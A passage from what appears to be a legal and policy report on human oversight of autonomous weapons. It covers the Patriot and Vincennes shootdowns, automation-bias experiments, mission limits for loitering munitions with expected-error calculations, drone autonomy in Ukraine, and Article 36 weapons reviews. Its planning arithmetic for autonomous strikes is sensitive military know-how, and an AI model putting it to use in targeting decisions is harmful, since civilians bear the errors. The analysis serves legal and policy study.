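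The Army had plenty of warning. CBS News cites a 1996 Pentagon report that Patriot had "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s, meaning it often targeted friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army had fitted the system to its users, quotes official criticism of training based on "rote drills". He traces the operators' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking, but operator training didn't include this information.

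### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, which combines radar tracking with weapons control, but the captain made the decision to fire. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to compare what the crew reported with what Aegis had recorded.

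The cruiser was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had made the ship heel sharply. The captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after radar first detected the airliner. He had learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided, and had less than a minute to make the decision. The airliner was heading for the ship and didn't answer repeated radio warnings.

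Early on, an operator picked up an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it left the airport. The crew kept the F-14 label, although they never detected the code again. Later, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser had the same information but passed on the report without checking it.

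Medical officers who studied the crew suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of what is happening misread evidence that doesn't fit. Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, given the gunfight, the unanswered warnings and the lack of time.

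*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents the shootdown as a case of people distrusting a machine. It says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The official investigation doesn't support this. Crowe wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that this was a matter for human judgement. People misreported the altitude, which Aegis had recorded correctly.

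Training crews to doubt the computer might have saved the Tornado, which the computer had misclassified, but the crew of the Vincennes needed to look at the computer's altitude reading and believe it. Crowe wanted a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, since the ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports as the captain approached a decision to fire. Teaching operators just to trust machines more, or less, would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. Operators need to know which outputs are reliable, and to check the ones that a decision to fire depends on.

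### What experiments show about automation bias

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on the subject in 2022, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft under time limits of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing.

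People changed their answers more often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. Over-reliance on the AI was highest among people who knew a little about the technology and lower among those who knew a lot. This is worrying for armies that give operators only a short introductory course.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers only a little more than half as often. The rates were 14% against 23% in the paper's descriptive tables and 6.5% against 11.6% in its main comparison. The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing.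 Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them.

The researchers measured automation bias directly in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer. The young members of the public followed an AI's wrong advice and abandoned a correct answer in 9% of these trials.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, although they don't claim to have proved it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, so they had less reason to change their minds. The two surveys also took place three years apart, and people became much more familiar with AI in that time.

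Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much stronger effects in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or allies, then had to identify them from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. They could not look at the marked image again, whereas in the easier aircraft rounds the evidence was still available. This suggests that advice has the most influence when people can't check it, as is the case for many operators looking at a symbol on a radar screen.

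There is less evidence on serving officers. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, in which military respondents trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how forces should use and oversee it. These opinions don't show what the respondents would do in the last ten seconds before a shot.

The experiments also test approval more than supervision. Participants knew that a target was coming and had to answer every time, while a supervisor may have to spot one error after hours of correct engagements. None of the participants was tired, under fire or answerable to a commander. Experience doesn't necessarily prevent mistakes. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, so people could become less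 effective at supervising a weapon as it improves.

These results make it plausible that trained crews will rely too much on a machine, but they don't show how often a particular crew will do so. The Patriot operators had far more training than anyone in these experiments, and that training had taught them to trust the system. What crews learn in training probably matters more than whether they are soldiers.

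### Human mistakes and machine mistakes

Someone who wants to remove the supervisor could fairly cite the Vincennes. Fear would not have caused software reading its own altitude data to report a climbing aircraft as descending. People also make such mistakes in slower fighting. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which Ramos authorised his Rangers to fire on the wrong location after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to it. Two Rangers were wounded.

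Ramos nevertheless wants people to keep making these decisions in close ground combat, although he accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude. He thinks AI might have helped him by flagging contradictions in the reports, but that it can't judge what a child crouching by a road is doing. His experience is good evidence for giving commanders such help, but weaker evidence that software could never judge better, because that depends partly on future technology.

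CNAS gives a stronger reason for keeping people involved, which is that individuals tend to make different mistakes, while identical machines can all repeat the same one. The day after the Tornado shootdown, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar. CNAS argues that Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft without people to intervene. People can also use knowledge that a system lacks. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five.

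But people's mistakes aren't always independent. Three other members of the Vincennes crew supported the false report of a descent, and investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that conclusion separately. Patriot crews had the same training and the same trust in the system. A second supervisor adds much less protection if both supervisors have heard the same report or taken the same course.

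The supervisors didn't stop the Patriot errors within seconds either. Commanders had eleven days between the two shootdowns to change the procedures, and the change they made didn't prevent the second. A weapon that engages a target every five seconds could use up its ammunition before commanders changed anything. People are therefore a useful safeguard against repeated machine errors only if the weapon acts slowly enough, or holds few enough shots, for them to step in.

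### Which remedies would help

The three shootdowns make a rough test of the usual proposals. The answers below are judgements about what might have happened.

| Remedy | Tornado | F/A-18 | Iranian airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firing without a person's order | No, by CNAS's account the operator approved | Probably | No, the captain gave the order |
| Better displays | Perhaps, if they showed why the computer saw a missile | Probably, if they showed that "ready" meant "fire" | Probably, if they showed the climb |
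| Training to question the system | Probably | Perhaps | No, its altitude data were right |
| Waiting longer | Probably | Perhaps | Yes, but at great risk had it been a fighter |

Slower modes give people more time, but they can leave a weapon unable to fire when it is needed. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that getting permission was often impractical against ballistic missiles because there was so little time. Iraq fired no more of them, so the restriction was never tested against one. The earlier standby order also shows that a slower mode needs testing with the people who will use it, since the officer who gave the fatal order thought that order was only a preparation.

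Default refusal means that the weapon holds fire unless a person confirms the target in time. It amounts to human approval and protects against a supervisor who is distracted or too slow, but not against one who is confidently wrong. If nobody responds when a loitering weapon finds a howitzer, the usual result is that the gun escapes. If nobody responds when a missile is approaching a ship, the ship could be lost. The case for default refusal is therefore strong in planned attacks but weak in urgent defence. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against large missile salvos, where approving every shot could overwhelm the crew.

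Giving each supervisor fewer weapons mainly shortens the time needed to notice an error. If one person checks ten screens in turn for three seconds each, an error on one screen could go unseen for 27 seconds. That would raise the total stopping time from 20 seconds to 47 and the number of wrongful engagements from four to about nine. With two screens, the extra delay is at most three seconds. An alarm could direct the supervisor to the right screen, but only if the system can detect its own mistake. The safe number of weapons per supervisor also depends on how often the weapons fire and how hard each error is to recognise, so this calculation can't determine it.

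Better displays are probably the cheapest improvement. They should show what mode the weapon is in, what the next order will do, and the few facts that could reveal a mistake. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, designs that make users verify an output independently work best, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A good display won't help someone who doesn't look at it, as the petty officer on the Vincennes showed.

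Training has a mixed record. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, and to train on confusing scenarios with surprises. By 2017, according to Hawley, trainees were learning to question the system's classifications. But courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved on before becoming really proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. Inserting unannounced false targets into simulated shifts would be a better check than another classroom course. It would also measure the stopping time, which otherwise has to be guessed.

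Patriot and Aegis are old systems, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that criticisms of one kind of military AI don't always apply to another. A drone that recognises vehicles with learned software will make different errors from a radar that classifies flight paths. Its supervisor still has to complete the same five steps, and may find the second harder if the software gives no clear reason for its choice.

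ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that a weapon's design largely determines the conditions for oversight, and that certification should examine those conditions before the government awards a contract. If a weapon fires every five seconds and takes 20 seconds to stop, its commander cannot rely on the supervisor to prevent a wrongful engagement. The commander must then meet their legal duties mainly through limits set in advance, or use a different weapon.

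## Setting limits before the weapon is activated

If a supervisor can't stop a weapon in time, the last person who can make a legal judgement is the commander who activates it. Lawyers disagree about whether a judgement made that early can satisfy the law, but the judgement would at least have to cover every strike the weapon could make under its instructions.

According to the ICRC, people can foresee what an autonomous weapon will do only if strict limits keep the number of potential outcomes small. If a weapon searches for "vehicles" across a whole district for a day, nobody could foresee everything that might trigger it.

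### Turning rules of engagement into settings

Some limits exist before the commander starts planning, including any conditions from the weapons review. Buchan argues that reviews should determine whether the state may field a complex technology and also help commanders understand how to use it lawfully. Higher headquarters then issues rules of engagement, which can be stricter than the law for political or military reasons. The commander and the legal adviser can tighten these limits for a mission but not loosen them.

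The US Department of Defense directive requires anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the applicable rules of engagement, but it doesn't provide special rules for these weapons. Ordinary rules are difficult to reuse because they have to be turned into settings that the weapon's software can apply. A rule that allows a soldier to fire at someone showing "hostile intent", for example, relies on the soldier to interpret what that person is doing.

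An order for the loitering weapon over farmland might allow it to engage only self-propelled howitzers, inside a box that stops 500 metres short of the village, from 14:00 to 14:20, and no more than twice. It might also require the weapon to hold fire if it detects people within 100 metres, and to return to its launch point if it loses its link for 30 seconds. The adviser should check the settings loaded into the weapon as well as the written order, because one mistyped coordinate could put the village inside the box.

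Buchan doubts that commanders and their advisers in the field will always have the technical knowledge to review an AI weapon themselves. They would therefore need the conditions from the weapons review in a form they can use, such as a maximum level of civilian traffic in which the weapon may operate.

### What each limit does

Limiting the weapon to objects that are military by nature reduces the risk that a target will lose its military status after activation. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one that targets the utility trucks soldiers use and could strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The limit fails if the software classifies objects as howitzers that the commander would not. It can also fail at night or in fog, so the commander needs to know how the sensors perform in the conditions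 expected that day.

Limiting a weapon to a set area protects people outside it and lets the commander study the ground inside. But the limit only works if the weapon can determine its location, and an enemy can jam or fake satellite signals. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that navigate by comparing roads, rivers and other terrain with stored satellite images. This makes them less dependent on satellite navigation, although snow or bomb damage could change the landmarks.

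**Duration.** A short mission leaves less time for the scene to change and exposes fewer civilians to the weapon. The time limit should run from when someone last looked at the area, not from when the search begins. If a drone flies for 40 minutes to reach its area and then searches for 20, the commander's information could be an hour old by the end.

A cap on the number of engagements stops a software fault from using up all the weapon's ammunition, but it doesn't make the first strike more likely to be right. The cap has to cover the whole force as well as each weapon.

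The commander can restrict activation according to how many civilians are expected, for example by allowing it only when a road is quiet or after civilians have left. This reduces mistaken strikes and harm to people near lawful targets. The ICRC would go further and confine these weapons to situations with no civilians or civilian objects present. Any such limit depends on a forecast, which a market day or a sudden evacuation can make wrong.

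The weapon can return the decision to a person when its confidence is low, when people are near the target or when it detects something unfamiliar. This fails if the weapon makes a mistake with high confidence. Nobody will receive the request if the link is down, so the order must specify what the weapon does without an answer. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that can respond to jammed navigation by returning home or by flying on until it regains the signal. Flying on may be sensible for a reconnaissance drone, but it could take an armed one outside its approved area.

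**Automatic shutdown** ends the mission even if nobody can reach the weapon. A 1907 treaty already required certain sea mines to become harmless if their users lost control of them. The ICRC wants a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism in weapons that people can't monitor and stop, with a separate deactivation feature as a backup. Shutdown can also be dangerous, since a drone that switches itself off may leave live explosives in a field, and one that destroys itself over a road may injure people below.

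American policy requires two of these limits. Under the directive, autonomous weapons must complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If they can't, they must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Paul Scharre notes in a 2023 CNAS commentary that the directive's previous version limited only time, and concludes that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

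This requirement constrains commanders only loosely, because the directive sets no maximum area or duration. A commander who intended to search a province for a week would meet this part of the directive. The policy may also change, since the president ordered the Pentagon in a June 2026 memorandum to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

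### Working out the expected errors

Simple arithmetic can help a commander choose between limits. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the loitering weapon operates for two hours over farmland where 30 civilian vehicles pass each hour. Its false identification rate is 1%, meaning it wrongly classes one in 100 civilian vehicles it meets as a target. Assume it engages everything it classes as a target and doesn't run out of bombs.

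expected wrongful engagements = civilian vehicles per hour × hours × false identification rate

If a weapon operates for two hours, meets 30 civilian vehicles an hour, and has a 1% chance of wrongly engaging each one, the expected number of wrongful engagements is 30 × 2 × 0.01, or 0.6. The chance of at least one is about 45% (1 − 0.99^60). If the weapon operates for only 20 minutes, it meets ten civilian vehicles, the expected number falls to 0.1, and the chance of at least one falls to about 10%.

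If the weapon also made an average of 1.8 correct engagements in the two hours, it would make 2.4 in total, of which 0.6, or a quarter, would be wrong. A weapon that correctly ignores 99% of civilian vehicles can therefore be wrong in one engagement out of four, because it meets so many more civilian vehicles than howitzers.

The table shows how different limits change these results. It assumes that vehicles and howitzers turn up at random and at steady average rates.

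| Plan | Correct engagements | Wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one wrongful | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 1.8 | 0.6 | 45% | 25% |
| 20 minutes | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10% | 25% |
| Two hours, stopping after one engagement | 0.7 | 0.23 | 23% | 25% |
| Two hours, with a tenth of the civilian traffic | 1.8 | 0.06 | 6% | 3% |
| Two hours, with a 3% false identification rate | 1.8 | 1.8 | 84% | 50% |

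Shortening the mission or capping engagements reduces mistakes and correct strikes in the same proportion. Reducing civilian traffic is much better because it prevents mistakes without reducing the number of howitzers hit. If the commander can choose, running the mission at an hour when the road is nearly empty is therefore better than shortening it.

The last row shows why relying on a single error rate can mislead. A weapon that tests well at noon might make three times as many mistakes at dusk. Testers establish the rate, but the commander has to ask whether the test conditions resembled the current ones.

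Mistakes may also come in clusters. If the software misreads one kind of farm trailer, it may make no errors on most days and then strike several trailers on the day of the harvest. The average could still be 0.6 mistakes per mission, with the harm concentrated in a few missions. That is a good reason to cap the number of engagements, even though the cap doesn't improve the share that are correct.

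### Why accuracy doesn't settle legality

The number of wrongful engagements depends on civilian traffic as well as the false identification rate. A weapon with a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the example, would make the same 0.6 wrongful engagements on average in two hours if it operated beside a road with 300 civilian vehicles an hour.

Even the expected number of errors doesn't determine whether activating the weapon is legal. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle, such as a troop carrier, would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected" to trigger strikes. A 45% chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle seems to fit this description. It is much less clear whether a 10% chance does, because the ICRC gives no percentage.

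The duty to take precautions also requires comparing the autonomous weapon with the alternatives. If a pilot watching a video feed could feasibly find the same howitzers with half as many mistakes, that would count strongly against the weapon, however well it had scored in tests.

A proportionality judgement needs information that isn't in the table. The 1.8 correct strikes may also kill civilians nearby. The calculation counts vehicles rather than people, so it treats a car with one driver the same as a bus with 40 passengers. Lawyers would normally consider a strike on a misidentified bus under the rules on distinction and precautions, because proportionality concerns the harm expected from attacking a military objective. But a commander who knows that some mistakes are likely can't sensibly ignore those passengers when making the decision.

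The table doesn't contain the military advantage either. Destroying howitzers that are shelling a crowded evacuation route gives a far greater advantage than destroying the same guns once they have run out of ammunition. So an attack could be lawful for one commander and unlawful for another with identical error estimates.

### Ships, bases and fenced ground

Ship defence is the best-established use of these limits. The Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than 20 other states have adopted it. Sari notes that the gun can search for a threat, evaluate it, fire and assess the result without input from its operator. It targets objects approaching through the air, usually where there are few civilians, and its crew can intervene.

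The American directive exempts weapons of this kind from its special senior review if an operator supervises them and they engage objects, not people, in local defence against urgent or massed attacks on crewed ships or bases. The exemption also covers networked weapons positioned away from the base they defend.

The weak point of limits set before activation is the assumption that only valid targets will come near the weapon. The Patriot shootdowns happened in airspace full of friendly aircraft, so a limit on target type that worked against missiles did much less to protect a returning jet.

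On land, forces can try to keep civilians away from the weapon. The ICRC reports that many current autonomous weapons stay in one place, that people supervise almost all of them, and that most operate only where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. Landmines are the exception, and their history shows how such limits can fail. A 1996 treaty required measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long certain mines stay active, but a fence protects civilians only while someone maintains it, and the troops responsible may leave. Most states decided these measures weren't enough for anti-personnel mines and agreed to ban them in 1997.

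In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) examines three missions for autonomous weapons: protection, terrain denial and attacks on critical targets. Protecting a ship has natural limits, because the threat flies towards the defender. Terrain denial depends on keeping civilians out of the area. A weapon sent to find a critical target has neither advantage, so its commander must rely more on the limits in its orders.

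### Drones that finish an attack without a link

In Ukraine, radio jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot shortly before impact. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have a "target lock". A person identifies the target on the video feed and marks it, and the software follows it for the last few seconds, even if the link fails. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relays this description from Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He says a steep dive can also break a drone's satellite connection.

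One Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, works within very tight limits. It guides a drone over the final 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine, which would take at most 20 seconds at an assumed speed of 25 metres a second. The drone can make only one strike, on an object that a person has just seen. The ICRC doesn't count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target chosen in advance. Ukraine's official position, as reported in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, is that a human must make every decision to strike.

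The pilot can't call off the attack after the link fails, so a car that pulls up beside the target in those 20 seconds is in danger. The software may also switch to a different object on the way. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

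RBC-Ukraine reports that the first ten test launches with the TFL-1 all hit their targets. This is encouraging, but ten hits in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. The launches also don't show whether the pilots had marked lawful targets, which remains the pilots' responsibility.

Ukraine has also used limits based on place. In June 2025, in an operation known as Spiderweb, it smuggled drones close to Russian airbases in lorries and attacked the aircraft there. According to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, continued along planned routes using AI, and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. Military aircraft parked at an airbase are close to the most favourable case a commander could find, because they are military by nature,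 few civilians are nearby, and planners can study the site for months.

Other drones have more autonomy. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian long-range drones can switch to autonomous control for their final approach and analyse live video to identify military equipment. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for the target by itself. The expert warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight alone could endanger civilians or friendly forces.

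Russia's V2U shows how wide the limits on flight distance and time can be. Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons* reports that the drone can fly for up to an hour at 60 kilometres an hour and strike without human intervention. Both the distance and the time are over 100 times those of the TFL-1's final approach. On a longer flight, the drone could meet more civilian vehicles, and more time will have passed since anyone checked the ground below. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance hit Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. In a city the size of Kyiv, a target profile for military vehicles would be a weak safeguard even if the software worked as designed.

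A commander may not be able to tell from a drone's model name which kind of autonomy it has. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes separate software packages that manufacturers can integrate into different drones, so two drones that look identical could need very different limits.

### Do limits go stale?

Critics of advance limits point out that the situation can change as soon as the weapon is in the air. The ICRC itself warns of a significant risk that changes will invalidate the commander's judgements, and says the risk grows with the size of the area, the length of the operation and the pace of events.

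Suppose an evacuation begins just after the commander activates the loitering weapon, and civilian traffic rises from 30 vehicles an hour to 300. Over two hours, the weapon would meet 600 vehicles and make six wrongful engagements on average. Commanders can reduce this risk by setting narrower and shorter limits. A 20-minute mission would lower the average to one wrongful engagement, but the chance of at least one would still be about 63%.

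A better safeguard would be to have the weapon check the commander's assumption by counting passing vehicles and stopping if more than ten pass in five minutes. Normal traffic would bring two or three in that time, so false alarms would be rare. The evacuation would trigger the limit in a little over two minutes. Counting vehicles is easier than deciding which ones are lawful targets, but the limit wouldn't help if traffic stayed light and the next vehicle was a school bus.

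Short limits also make each mission less likely to succeed. At the rates in the example, about three out of four 20-minute missions would end without hitting a howitzer, so a commander might be tempted to renew the mission each time it expired. Six consecutive 20-minute missions would expose 60 civilian vehicles and lead to 0.6 wrongful engagements, the same as one two-hour mission. Renewal makes the attack safer only if someone checks the area again and is prepared to refuse the renewal.

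The reply is therefore strongest at sea or over a military airfield, where little is likely to change in 20 minutes. It can also work on farmland if another drone is watching the roads. In a town, a street can fill with people while the weapon is on its way, so a commander who can't keep a person in contact with the weapon should normally use something else.

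## Reviewing a weapon before it is fielded

Some of the limits on a commander come from the weapons review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. Reviewers can spend months on questions that nobody could answer in the seconds before a strike, but they don't know where, when or against whom the weapon will be used.

### What triggers a review

The duty to review a weapon starts when a state studies it and continues through development, purchase and entry into service. Buchan thinks a light check is enough at the study stage, with a fuller one during development. The check before entry into service can be shorter if the weapon has already passed the earlier ones. Starting early makes problems cheaper to fix. Engineers can easily add a video link while a drone is still being designed, but fitting one to thousands of finished drones could cost more than the drones are worth.

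Armed forces can also adopt software built for other purposes. Police might develop a program that follows suspects through a city's cameras, and the army might later want to use it to find enemy fighters. According to Buchan, the state must review the program as soon as it decides to put it to military use.

A state that buys a weapon abroad has to do its own review, even if the seller's government has done one. The manufacturer may have exaggerated the weapon's accuracy, and the buyer may use it with different equipment or in different surroundings. A drone that recognises tanks well in a desert could do much worse in a snowy forest. Buchan thinks that if a company develops a weapon for the open market, the company's home state must review the weapon once officials examine it, for example when they consider an export licence.

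A weapon also counts as new after a material change. Buchan adds that a state must repeat a review when its own legal obligations change. States that joined a treaty restricting autonomous weapons would therefore have to repeat their reviews of weapons they had already approved.

### Which systems need a review

Article 36 covers new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Lawyers widely agree that a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, and many states include the parts it needs to work. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, say that reviewers of a missile must also consider the targeting sensor it carries. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system as one weapon because its software runs continuously from identifying an incoming rocket to engaging it.

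A means of warfare is equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan concludes that Lavender and the Gospel fit this description even though people make the final decisions, because both systems help identify whom or what to attack. He says the same of Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks people to their homes. A method of warfare is a general way of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones, rather than the tactics of a particular unit.

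Malicious software is a weapon if it causes physical damage, for instance by wrecking a power station's turbines. Some states, including France and Germany, also treat certain cyber operations as attacks even if they only disable computers or alter data. Software for those operations would need a review too.

The table applies Buchan's reading of Article 36.

| System | Review needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
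| Sensor that guides a missile | Yes | The missile can't work without it |
| Software that ranks targets for a person | Yes | It directly affects what a force attacks |
| Software used only for navigation | No | It doesn't help to choose or strike targets |
| Malware that destroys machinery | Yes | It causes physical damage |
| Malware that only deletes data | Disputed | States disagree about whether this is an attack |
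| A plan to attack with drone swarms | Yes | It is a method of warfare |

This reading makes sense for targeting software, because a program that determines which buildings a commander is shown can affect civilians more than a new warhead does. The boundary is less clear for other software. Buchan cites a test under which a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information used in targeting. The database that mislabelled the school in Minab might meet that test, but so might an ordinary spreadsheet. States could limit the duty to review to software that identifies or ranks targets, but reviewers would then have to examine how that software handles old or wrong entries in the databases it uses.

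American reviews are narrower, covering weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods of warfare in general. A 1979 US Army regulation defines a weapon system as the weapon and only those operating components that directly injure people or damage property. Under that definition, a program such as Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't strike them, would probably not need a weapons review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-run chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right, which would close most of this gap in review.

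ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth's September 2026 memorandum spares systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review. This is reasonable for a microphone used to warn a guard about an approaching drone. But if the same microphone is used to aim an automatic gun, reviewers should examine the microphone and the gun together.

### Who carries out the review

Article 36 doesn't say who must conduct the review. Some states have standing committees, while others appoint reviewers for each case or leave it to one official. Buchan thinks even a battlefield commander could do it with a legal adviser's help, though probably not for a complex AI system.

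Reviewers also need expertise beyond the law of armed conflict. If an army wants software that watches a whole city for threats, its reviewers have to consider whether the right to privacy applies abroad and in wartime. European states may also have to meet the European Court of Human Rights' eight-part test for mass surveillance. The review doesn't have to cover cost, military usefulness or ethics.

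Reviewers need a description of the weapon and its intended use, test results, computer models, and studies of its effects on health and the environment. For an AI weapon, they also need to know how the developers trained it. Much of this information may be available only from the company that built the weapon, which has an interest in the weapon passing review. Reviewers can depend less on the company by having government engineers repeat some of its tests.

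Buchan lists four reasons why good test results may not be enough for modern AI. The developers may be unable to explain the system's decisions, so its success could be "more luck than judgement". The training data may have been incomplete or biased. A system that keeps learning may start to behave in ways that nobody tested. And an enemy may deceive the system, for example by altering a school bus so that the software identifies it as a military transport. He says technical experts must satisfy the reviewers on these points.

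Reviewers shouldn't require a full explanation of every decision a weapon makes, because nobody can fully explain a human soldier's decisions either. An explanation is most valuable for conditions that the tests didn't cover. If a weapon has been tested thoroughly over open sea, reviewers can rely on the results there without knowing exactly how the software works. They would need to know much more before approving it for use in a harbour.

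### The legal questions

The Pentagon's law-of-war manual gives American reviewers three questions:

1. Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury, meaning suffering that serves no military purpose?
2. Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate?
3. Does it belong to a class of weapons that the law specifically prohibits?

A "yes" to any of them rules the weapon out. If all the answers are "no", the reviewers then check for restrictions on how forces may use that type of weapon. They can also recommend training or instructions to help troops follow the law.

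British reviewers ask similar questions but add one about severe damage to the natural environment, which Additional Protocol I prohibits. They also consider how the law is likely to develop. Buchan thinks this is a way to save money, because a state won't want to pay for a weapon that a new treaty may soon ban. The United Kingdom reviews equipment it buys from other armed forces even if they have already reviewed it.

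Australia published a guide to its review procedure in 2024. Its reviewers can find a weapon generally lawful but attach "employment considerations" about how forces should use it. Australia plans to extend the review of autonomous weapons over their whole life, including their time in service.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | National policy | Article 36 | Article 36 |
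| Reviewers | Lawyers authorised by the armed services and defence agencies | Military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence research centre | Defence department lawyers |
| Scope | Weapons and weapon systems | Weapons, means and methods | Weapons, means and methods |
| Special feature | Extra senior review for some autonomous weapons | Considers likely future law | Plans reviews throughout an autonomous weapon's life |

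The Australian approach looks best suited to software because the reviewers stay involved after the weapon enters service, but it also needs the most staff. The British practice of considering possible future rules is useful while states are negotiating them, but reviewers can only guess what they will be.

Lawyers also disagree about the Martens Clause, which appears in Additional Protocol I and older treaties. Where no specific rule applies, the clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Some think reviewers must test each weapon against these principles directly, which could rule out many weapons that choose human targets by themselves. Buchan thinks state practice doesn't support this view, and that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules. The United States has said that the clause doesn't prohibit any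 particular weapon.

### Why a shell is easier to review

An artillery shell behaves in much the same way wherever a crew fires it. Tests can establish its range, its accuracy and the injuries its fragments cause. A crew can still decide to use it illegally by aiming at a hospital, but reviewers don't have to predict that decision, because Article 36 only requires them to consider a weapon's normal or expected use.

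The loitering weapon from the earlier examples makes some of the choices a crew would otherwise make. Whether it strikes a lawful target depends on where it is searching, which software it is running and what settings the commander has loaded. The same weapon, with the same software and settings, might be safe over an empty training range but dangerous beside a village on market day.

Under the American test for inherently indiscriminate weapons, reviewers consider whether forces can direct the weapon at military objectives at all and whether they can limit its effects. This test doesn't capture this difference well, because a loitering weapon that can reliably find warships in open water passes, however badly it would perform in a town. Article 36 suits the problem better because its phrase "some or all circumstances" requires reviewers to consider the town as well.

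In Buchan's example, a soldier who fires into a wood because she hears rustling probably commits an indiscriminate attack, but the same shot is probably lawful if she has intelligence that the enemy is about to attack from that wood. Reviewers can't make this judgement in advance because they can't know what intelligence a commander will have, but they can check whether a weapon makes the rules on attacks harder to follow.

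### Reviewing each function

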